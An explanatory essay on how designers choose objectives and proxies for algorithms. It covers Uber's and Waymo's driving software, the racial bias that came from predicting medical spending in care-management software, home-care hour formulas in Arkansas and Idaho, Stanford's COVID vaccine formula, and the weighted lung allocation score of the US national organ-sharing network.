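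This omission was in how the software predicted people's paths, not in its cost function. The software was supposed to avoid anyone whose predicted path crossed the car's, but it predicted this woman's path wrongly because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross where she did. Giving pedestrians' safety more weight would not have helped while the software forecast that she would stay out of the way.

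Uber's emergency rules are closer to a choice of objective. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. It then waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not use all the braking it was allowed, even though doing so would have made the impact less severe. Gerdes and Thornton would let the car steer as abruptly as necessary to avoid a person, but Uber prioritized limiting abrupt braking over reducing harm to the person.

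The car was traveling at about 43 miles per hour when it detected the emergency, and it hit her at 39. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would have hit her at about 35 if it had started braking at once within both limits. After the crash, Uber let braking increase faster, at up to 20 meters per second cubed. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the calculation gives an impact speed of about 23.

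Uber adopted its rules because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger, which could also injure people. In 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended Uber's car. Uber also expected the operator to handle emergencies. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight among the contributing factors.

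Even so, the false alarms may not have required such strict rules. Uber later removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable crash and had the software keep each object's past positions. It told the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the woman and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.6 meters per second squared, well under half the limit, so a correct forecast would have let it avoid hitting her without braking hard.

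### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 cases of Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's had recorded nine.

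Waymo updated its software by November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based partly on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports the same. NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

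In the best-documented case of a Waymo car passing a school bus, the mistake was evidently a remote worker's, and the case doesn't suggest that Waymo's cost function gives too little weight to the law. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as summarized in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and sent a question to a worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car's software evidently treated active signals as a reason to wait.

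According to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026), Waymo also met with the Austin district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions." This suggests that Waymo considered recognition part of the problem. But a badly chosen cost or constraint could still have contributed to the other incidents, and outsiders can't check without the logs.

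Operating hours are one choice that outsiders can see. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. A district spokesperson said Waymo "refused to cease operations," according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Stopping service during those hours would have protected the children whatever was wrong with the software. Waymo's managers chose to keep the cars running, and they could do so without an engineer writing that choice into a cost function.

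Waymo says that none of the incidents in Austin involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do break this law often. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and Waymo cites more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But we can't use that total to compare human drivers with Waymo's cars without knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus.

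The absence of collisions isn't very reassuring either. The law exists partly because a child may step out from behind the bus before a driver can see her. A planner constrained only to avoid hitting people it has detected could still drive past a bus stop that appears empty. Treating this law as a cost to weigh against delay seems a poor idea.

### Speed near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road between stopped vehicles. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo estimates, using its own peer-reviewed model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

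If Waymo is right, the car perceived the girl promptly and reacted well. The remaining factor is its speed before she appeared, when the planner had to allow for children it couldn't see. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. This car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, so the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253, or about 16². On these rounded figures, a car traveling at 16 miles per hour would have stopped roughly where this one hit her. NHTSA's investigation covers the car's "intended behavior in school zones," which partly depends on how much delay Waymo accepts to protect children the car may not see.

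### More assertive driving

Caution also burdens other people. Lung and Carlson report that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. Gerdes and Thornton describe an earlier problem from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Its cars waited at four-way stops while human drivers rolled through. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when that was safer.

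A self-driving car may start to drive more assertively because the company gave more weight to travel time or less to risk in its cost function. The company may instead have improved the car's forecasts, which lowers the estimated risk of the same maneuver. Tolksdorf and colleagues show in a simulated merge that a car's behavior can change while the weights stay the same. The car accelerated into a narrow gap when the planner assumed that other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap farther back when the planner assumed that they were unsure. To find out which explanation is right for a deployed car, an investigator would need the estimated risks as well as the maneuvers.

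### Animals on the road

Animals barely appear in these designs. Gerdes and Thornton's rules give a dog the same protection as a traffic cone, since both come under "any other object." The car should still avoid the dog if it can do so without hitting a person or vehicle. The Munich harm scale scores a collision as zero if it harms no human, so running over a dog would count only if it endangered somebody. Knox and colleagues come closest to including animals. They suggest that designers might separate a collision penalty into harm to humans and animals, harm to objects, and repair costs.

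A car's perception system can leave animals out before the cost function is applied. Uber's 2018 software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists or "other," and assumed that anything in "other" would stay where it was. It would presumably have treated a dog trotting toward the road as an obstacle only once the dog was directly in the car's way.

None of this shows how a Waymo car weighs hitting a cat against braking hard. The federal investigations described above concern people. Even a record of animals struck would not show this, because a small animal is hard to detect and may run under a car too late for any planner to avoid it.

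### The engineers' reply

Many engineers think such discussions exaggerate the importance of trade-offs. Gerdes and Thornton argue that a car can nearly always drive smoothly and obey the law while avoiding everyone. A well-designed car might avoid every collision that is physically avoidable. The rest would be so rare that people might accept an imperfect result in exchange for simple rules that clearly put human life first.

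The Uber crash largely supports them. Better forecasting would have let the car brake gently and early, which would have helped the woman far more than refining the car's ethical priorities. The same may be true of the school buses if the cause turns out to be faulty recognition.

The reply works less well for ordinary driving, because a planner can't be certain what anyone will do. A car that took no risks would never move, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, so "avoid all collisions" means keeping the chance of one acceptably low. The designer still has to choose how low that chance should be, and for whom. All three paths past the cyclist obey Gerdes and Thornton's rules, since none is supposed to hit her, and almost every trip passes without a collision. But if a fleet overtakes cyclists a million times a year, path A would seriously injure about one passenger and six cyclists, path B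 four of each, and path C nine cyclists and no passengers.

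## What have care-allocation algorithms counted as need?

A hospital with a few places in an expensive program wants to give them to the patients who need them most, but medical records have no entry for need. Someone has to choose a proxy, and that choice determines who gets the care.

### A program for the sickest patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programs get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

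*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Outsiders rarely learn how such software works, but the researchers had data on its inputs, scores and predicted outcome, and on the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was at or above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it prompted doctors to consider enrolling them.

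Ideally, the hospital would rank patients by how much the program would help each of them. That is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without the program. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to forecast needs. The software's maker chose total medical spending in the coming year as the target variable.

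The maker had decent reasons for using spending to measure need. Insurers already record spending for every patient, sicker people generally cost more, and the program is partly meant to save money. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness directly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

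The researchers then simulated closing this gap. They took the White patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

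### How an accurate forecast can rank the wrong people first

The software did not use race as a predictor, and its spending forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked only those forecasts would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

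Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer planned specialist visits and inpatient operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

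Suppose a program has two places and three candidates. Two of the candidates, Alice and Bernice, are equally ill, but Bernice skips many appointments because she lives two bus rides from the clinic and loses pay when she misses work.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Forecast spending | Actual spending | Rank by forecast | Rank by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | $14,000 | $14,200 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
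| Carol | 3 | $11,000 | $10,800 | 2 | 3 |
| Bernice | 5 | $9,000 | $8,900 | 3 | 1 (tied) |

Every forecast is within 2 percent of the actual figure, yet Carol gets the second place ahead of Bernice, who is sicker. A perfect forecast would have predicted $8,900 for Bernice and still ranked her last. The program could have helped her get to her appointments, but missing them kept her score low.

### What happened when the target changed

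Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and changed only the target variable. One predicted total spending, and another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays). The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

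| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the model's target from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model slightly worse at finding expensive patients. Avoidable spending is arguably a closer match for what these programs do, because they mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

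No new target came near 46.5 percent. The simulation that produced that figure used each patient's race and how ill the patient turned out to be, and a forecast that excludes race can use neither. The figure is best read as a measure of how large the gap was.

Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected very little of the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

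The researchers found the problem independently and contacted the maker after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to develop the approach further for a later version of the software.

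### Choosing among several reasonable targets

The experiment raises an awkward question for a hospital: if spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions are all defensible targets, which should it use? Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, offer a way to find out how much the answer matters, and for whom. They train a separate model for each target, put the forecasts on a common scale and combine them:

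score = α1·(spending) + α2·(avoidable spending) + α3·(chronic conditions)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With a fixed number of places, some patients, whom the paper calls "stable", are selected whatever the weights. Others are selected under some weights and rejected under others, so their care depends on a choice that somebody could reasonably have made differently.

Suppose the three invented patients are scored only on spending and chronic conditions, with each scale adjusted so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Alice scores 1 under any weights, so she is stable. If spending has weight α, Bernice scores 1 − α and Carol scores 0.4α. Bernice therefore gets the second place if the weight on spending is below about 71 percent, and Carol gets it otherwise.

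The choice of common scale can also change who gets the place. If the hospital instead uses each patient's rank on spending, Carol's value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the threshold drops to about 67 percent. At a weight of 70 percent, this change gives the place to Carol instead of Bernice. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention that the choice of scale influences results, but a hospital could easily treat it as a technicality.

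They tested the method on hospital data released by Obermeyer's team, which was partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy. Changing the weights on the three targets could change the decision for nearly 5 percent of patients. Keeping a single target and switching between models that predicted it almost equally well could change the decision for far fewer, slightly over 2 percent when the target was total spending and just over 1 percent when it was chronic conditions. The paper defines the two kinds of percentage differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of target matters more than refinements to the model.

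The researchers also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3 percent, and found 5 percent on total spending, zero on avoidable spending and 95 percent on chronic conditions. They had to choose the goal of maximizing that share themselves, because they could not derive it from the data.

When the hospital selected the top 10 percent, more than half of the patients chosen were the same under all weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if few patients are stable, meaning that changing the weights doesn't change whether they are selected, an institution should deliberate further or reconsider whether to use a model at all. Like any weighted sum, the score leaves out anything that isn't one of its terms, such as pain that nobody recorded. A patient can also be stable because every target misses her need in the same way.

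### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. On January 1, 2016, the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgment with an algorithm.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) describes how this affected Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work, and the state cut their hours from 46 to 35 a week. Legal Aid, which represented her in court, says 47 percent of participants lost hours.

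The state argued that the nurses' system had invited favoritism and that the new assessment was "much more objective." According to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, officials also said that a substantial percentage of people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had provided no evidence of favoritism and no data on how many people gained or lost hours.

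Brant Fries, a professor of public health at Michigan, and other researchers developed the assessment system. Arkansas officials adopted it, and a software company installed it. An assessor interviewed the person and entered the answers, which the computer converted into hours of care. Legal Aid's guide for clients, *ARChoices*, lists some of the answers that mattered, including a ventilator, pressure sores, certain diagnoses and how much help someone needed to turn over in bed. The question about eating covered getting food into the mouth, but not preparing the meal.

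The state lawsuit revealed two mistakes, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in the Verge in 2018. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours of care. Like a bad proxy, the coding error was harder to spot than the omission.

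A nurse at the bedside would have known about either condition but could no longer act on it. Fries said he had advised states to give people some room to adjust the results and to phase in changes for those already receiving care. He called what Arkansas did "really stupid." Whether the state could follow the first part of that advice was later disputed. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal Medicaid official wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours.

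Fries was less troubled that few people could understand the algorithm, saying that his washing machine wasn't simple either. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean. When Jacobs lost 11 hours, her son could see that she needed them, but he couldn't tell whether the state had decided to give her less care or the software had made a mistake. In Idaho, people whose home-care budgets fell by as much as 42 percent asked how the state had calculated them. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit later revealed that Idaho had thrown away most of the data it collected for the formula because it was so flawed, and had built the formula from the rest.

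In Arkansas, a federal judge found in 2016 that the state had not adequately explained the changes to participants. Seven more people sued in state court in January 2017, and Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* describes their claim that the state had hidden the algorithm from public input. In May 2018 the judge in that case barred the state from using the algorithm until the department had properly adopted rules for it (Associated Press, 2018). Both rulings concerned notice and procedure, and neither judge decided which conditions a home care formula should count.

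Arkansas then replaced the algorithm that had cut hours with a different system, which found 30 percent of participants ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. Many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit by three disabled people and promised changes to prevent further improper cuts, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports.

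### Stanford's first 5,000 vaccine doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for its first wave of staff. Only seven went to resident doctors, who are still in training and do much of the daily work on hospital wards. Stanford had more than 1,300 residents, according to Michigan Public (2020).

Stanford's leaders drew up a formula that gave each employee between 0 and 3.48 points. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, employees got points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, for meeting state health guidelines, and for working in a job or department with many COVID-19 cases and tests.

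Most residents fell between the two age limits. They also rotate between units, so many had no assigned location in the records. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) quotes an email from a chief resident explaining that they therefore received zero points for location. The formula had a term for exposure at work, but it used assigned location as the proxy, which failed for doctors who moved between the places where exposure was highest.

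Adding up points for age and exposure is also a questionable way to measure risk, because the chance of severe illness is the chance of infection *multiplied by* the chance that an infection becomes severe. Suppose a senior doctor working from home has a 1 percent chance of infection and a 10 percent chance that it would be severe, while a resident on a COVID-19 ward has chances of 20 percent and 1 percent. The resident's risk of severe illness is 2 in 1,000, twice the senior doctor's, and she could also infect her patients. A formula that adds points still gives the senior doctor points for his age, even though he hardly meets anyone.

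Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, gave another explanation in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). She wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders hadn't realized that almost none would be in the first 5,000. A formula can therefore look acceptable when doses are plentiful and still exclude nearly all of a group when they are scarce.

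Stanford's algorithm was a set of rules that people had written, without machine learning, and it would have been easy to check. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* asks why nobody caught the problem before Stanford used the rules. Sorting the first 5,000 names by job title would have revealed it. The journalist Karen Hao told Marketplace that residents had no part in the decision and no way to give feedback.

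The chief residents wrote in a letter that Stanford's leaders knew about the error on Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford Health Care's chief medical officer, declined to say whether they had. He said others had mistakenly treated lists meant for review as final. On Friday more than 200 residents and fellows protested, and Stanford dropped the formula. It asked departments to name the people at highest risk and made exposure at work the first consideration. By Monday night it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows, and faculty who had been offered early doses agreed to wait. Residents also gained representation on hospital committees.

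Sehgal made the fair point, in defense of the original approach, that giving more weight to exposure moves some other people further back, perhaps including older workers and those from neighborhoods where COVID-19 was spreading fastest. But the University of California, San Francisco, served both aims by putting everyone who worked in its high-risk areas, including cleaners, in the same priority group and drawing lots for the early appointments. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents.

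When a reporter showed Obermeyer Stanford's formula, he thought it gave too much weight to the risk of becoming seriously ill and too little to the risk of infection. He also objected to blaming "an error in the algorithm," since people at Stanford had designed it.

### When spending is the right thing to predict

An insurer has to set aside enough money to pay next year's bills, so it needs a forecast of spending. If Bernice is going to cost $8,900, budgeting $14,000 for her because she is as ill as Alice would be a mistake. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied forecast spending well for both Black and White patients.

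There is also a good argument for using spending to set payments to insurers. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, pays private plans for each person they enroll. If it paid the same amount for everyone, plans would make money by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. It therefore pays more for people whose age, sex and diagnoses have been associated with higher costs. Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019) accept in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* that this discourages plans from picking healthy customers.

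The argument weakens when past spending was too low. Bergquist and colleagues give an extreme example in which insurers lose money on people with cancer and restrict their care so tightly that each patient costs only $1,000. A regulator who bases payments on observed costs will then pay about $1,000 per patient, so insurers will still have a strong incentive to restrict care. The cost forecast is accurate partly because the low payment helps keep spending low.

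Adding predictors can make this worse. When the researchers added an indicator for low-income neighborhoods to Medicare's formula, the disparity grew, because people there had received less care and the formula could now predict lower spending for them. The researchers propose changing the spending figures before fitting the formula, replacing what the system spent on a group with what it should have spent. This improved the incentive to serve people in those neighborhoods, and did so even more when the formula also included the neighborhood indicator. The method assumes that plans spend more on people for whom they receive more, and it requires someone to decide the right level of spending. Medicare has made such judgments before. In the early 1990s it raised its fees for routine office visits relative to surgery because policymakers thought doctors should spend more time with patients.

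Spending is still used as a measure of need. In 2026 Medicare finished phasing in a revised formula for paying private plans, which regroups the diagnoses but still bases their values on past costs. It is harder to tell how many hospitals still use predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, because many vendors keep their models private. The 2019 study reported a successful trial of a new target and a plan to build it into the product, but this does not show that the industry has switched.

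Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a health system can keep a spending model for its budget and rank patients for care with a different score. The system would then budget $9,000 for Bernice, while the nurses would consider her five chronic conditions when deciding whom to call.

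## How are the terms chosen in organ allocation, where the choice is public?

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs in the United States, publishes the terms and weights used to score patients for a donated lung, along with the minutes of the committee that debates them. Anyone can therefore calculate how a patient would score, whereas people in Idaho had to sue to learn how the state calculated their home-care budgets.

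Until 2023 OPTN sorted lung candidates into groups, such as people with the donor's exact blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked each group by a medical score. Candidates just outside a circle could lose the lungs to someone less ill inside it. In March 2023 lungs became the first organ to move to "continuous distribution," which replaces the groups with one weighted sum, the lung composite allocation score. OPTN (2021) built it from five goals, and eight terms now serve them:

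| Goal | Term | Weight, 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| | Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | 4.72 |
| | Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Patient access | Under 18 when joining the waiting list | 20 | 18.89 |
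| | Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Each term first turns a fact about the patient into a rating between 0 and 100 percent, and the weight then multiplies the rating. The guide from HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, which oversees OPTN, gives every curve. For urgency the rating is

(25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24.

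A patient expected to live 300 days of the coming year gets an urgency rating of 3 percent, one expected to live 200 days gets 14 percent, and one expected to live 50 days gets 63 percent. The curve is steepest for the most urgent patients because they may die before another offer comes. Survival after a transplant is rated on a straight line, so each extra expected day adds the same amount, up to five years.

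The ratings for height and antibodies both use the formula (100^p − 1) / 99, where p is the share of donors whose lungs the patient can't use. A rise in p from 50 to 51 percent barely changes a patient's prospects, but a rise from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of usable donors.

### Where the weights came from

OPTN's lung committee chose the terms in 2019, guided by the National Organ Transplant Act and the federal regulation that implements it. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) groups them under two ethical principles, equity and utility. The law and OPTN's ethical guidance call for a balance between the two but don't specify a ratio, so the committee had to find one.

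The process began with a research firm estimating the weights that would have produced years of past matches under the old rules. These weights are hard to interpret without knowing the range over which each term can vary. Distance came out at 81 percent, but that figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with another 4,415 nautical miles away. Over the distances that lungs actually travel, the weight was far smaller.

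A survey followed in the summer of 2020. Participants compared two considerations at a time, such as urgency and access for children, and rated which should count more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). The analytic hierarchy process turns these ratings into weights. If urgency and efficiency were the only two considerations, rating urgency at 3 against efficiency would give them weights of 75 and 25 percent. With six considerations, the method finds the weights whose ratios best fit all of a person's answers.

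| Consideration | Survey | Score adopted for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for patients under 18 | 22% | 20% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% |
| Medical urgency | 18% | 25% |
| Candidate biology | 18% | 15% |
| Access for past organ donors | 11% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% |

A survey like this records only the opinions of the people who take part. This one had 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 percent of them. Patients made up 31 percent, a larger share than usually responds to OPTN's proposals. But most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, so people still waiting for a transplant were a minority even within that group. People who had died waiting could not be included.

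The mix of groups mattered because they disagreed. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of the organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, put past donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. The medical score then in use gave urgency two thirds of the weight and survival after transplant one third. Members of the general public nearly reversed these weights, giving urgency 36 percent and survival 64 percent.

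Averaging the ratings also required a judgment. Hospital professionals would have dominated if every person had counted equally, so the percentages in the table weight six groups equally, which gives each member of a small group more say. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and told it to read the written comments alongside the ratings.

The objection is a good reason not to call these weights the public's values. It is weaker against the committee's use of them, because the committee gave the two medical terms more weight than the survey had and cut the weight for past donors by more than half. Simulations of the waiting list then tested different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, and the proposal went to public comment.

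### What the simulations got wrong

In its public proposal, OPTN promised fewer deaths on the waiting list and a smaller share of lungs transported by air. It seems to have kept the first promise. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality, with no loss in short-term survival after transplant. Access also appears to have improved for short candidates and women. According to RT, a trade magazine for respiratory care, patients in the most urgent 5 percent were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. Medicine also changed over those years, so the score may not explain all of the improvement.

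However, lungs now travel farther, and the score disadvantaged a large group, patients with blood type O. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules had put patients with the donor's exact type first. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution and commented in a personal capacity, writes that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after March 2023, and that the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping that rule.

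OPTN corrected this in September 2023 by changing the blood type curve, and it left all the weights the same. If blood type were scored on the curve used for height, a type O patient, who can't use half of all donors, would get 0.43 points at today's weight. The present blood type curve gives her the full 4.72. At a November 2025 meeting, the lung committee's vice chair cited this change as evidence of how powerful the curves are, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025).

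### Five more points for distance

The committee was working on further help for type O patients when HRSA raised a different problem. Organ procurement organizations are supposed to offer lungs in order of score, but they were increasingly skipping down the list. In 2024, they allocated about 15 percent of lungs out of sequence. HRSA said the rise coincided with the new score, and that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most. One suspected cause was that the top of each list now included patients at many distant hospitals, which made allocation more complex.

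That complaint is serious because, if organizations ignore the list for one lung in seven, the negotiated weights don't decide who gets those lungs. OPTN's board told the committee to address this before doing more work on blood type.

The committee looked at simulations that gave distance more weight and a steeper curve. According to minutes of 17 November from OPTN (2025), the option it disliked least would shorten the median trip by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of hospitals among the top 25 candidates from 16 to 14. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly in the simulation, though chance could explain the increase. Short candidates would probably get somewhat fewer transplants. A representative of the national transplant registry pointed out that these candidates are disproportionately women, and that a short patient with type O blood has both disadvantages.

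The change was meant to improve compliance, but no simulation covered it. One participant said non-compliance could not be modeled because it depends on unpredictable human behavior, so the committee used the number of hospitals and the distance as proxies. A member doubted that these were connected to non-compliance, since hospitals get half an hour to answer for each patient and working through the top 20 takes at least 11 hours however close together the hospitals are. Others wanted OPTN to enforce the existing rules.

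Twelve committee members voted to change nothing until they had seen more data. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked a weight of 15 percent with the steeper curve and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2. The board's minutes (OPTN, 2025) record the committee's unanimous discomfort and data showing that out-of-sequence lung offers had already fallen close to their pre-2023 level.

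OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the board took the extra five points proportionally from everything else. The points for type O patients, whom the committee had been planning to help, fell from 5 to 4.72.

### Scoring two candidates

Ruth and Martin are invented adults who could use the same lungs. Ruth has type O blood, is too short for 60 percent of donors' lungs, and waits at a hospital 800 nautical miles from the donor. She can expect to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant, and 1,350 days of the following five years with one. Martin has type A blood, is the wrong height for 5 percent of donors' lungs, and waits at a hospital 100 nautical miles from the donor. His corresponding figures are 300 and 1,500 days. Neither has troublesome antibodies or has ever donated an organ.

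| Term | Ruth, before | Martin, before | Ruth, now | Martin, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.42 | 0.81 | 3.23 | 0.76 |
| Survival after transplant | 18.48 | 20.54 | 17.46 | 19.40 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Height | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 8.84 | 6.75 | 13.20 |
| **Total** | **35.34** | **30.50** | **32.87** | **33.66** |

Martin now receives the first offer, which would have gone to Ruth before the amendment. She is more urgent than he is, but the urgency term gives her only about two and a half points more, because even 200 days is far from the steep end of the curve. Her blood type helped her more than her urgency did.

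The public argument has mostly been about the five extra points of weight, but the new curve increased Martin's advantage for distance more. That advantage used to be 1.15 points. Raising the weight alone would have made it 1.73, and changing the curve alone would have made it 4.30. Together the two changes make it 6.45, which puts Martin ahead, though neither would have done so alone. Ruth would have outranked him from as far as 2,450 nautical miles away under the old formula, but she has to be within 747 under the new one.

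A child would probably rank above both of them, because joining the list before turning 18 adds 18.89 points. Someone who joins on her 18th birthday gets none of those points. Sinha calls this a cliff edge and proposes points that taper off until about 21. He also suggests that if distance must have more weight, all of the added weight should come from the children's points. He thinks children would still rank ahead of any adult.

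### Comment after the fact

The change took effect on 7 May 2026, and the formula was already ranking patients before the public commented on it. The board had to submit the change for public comment within six months, and it expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

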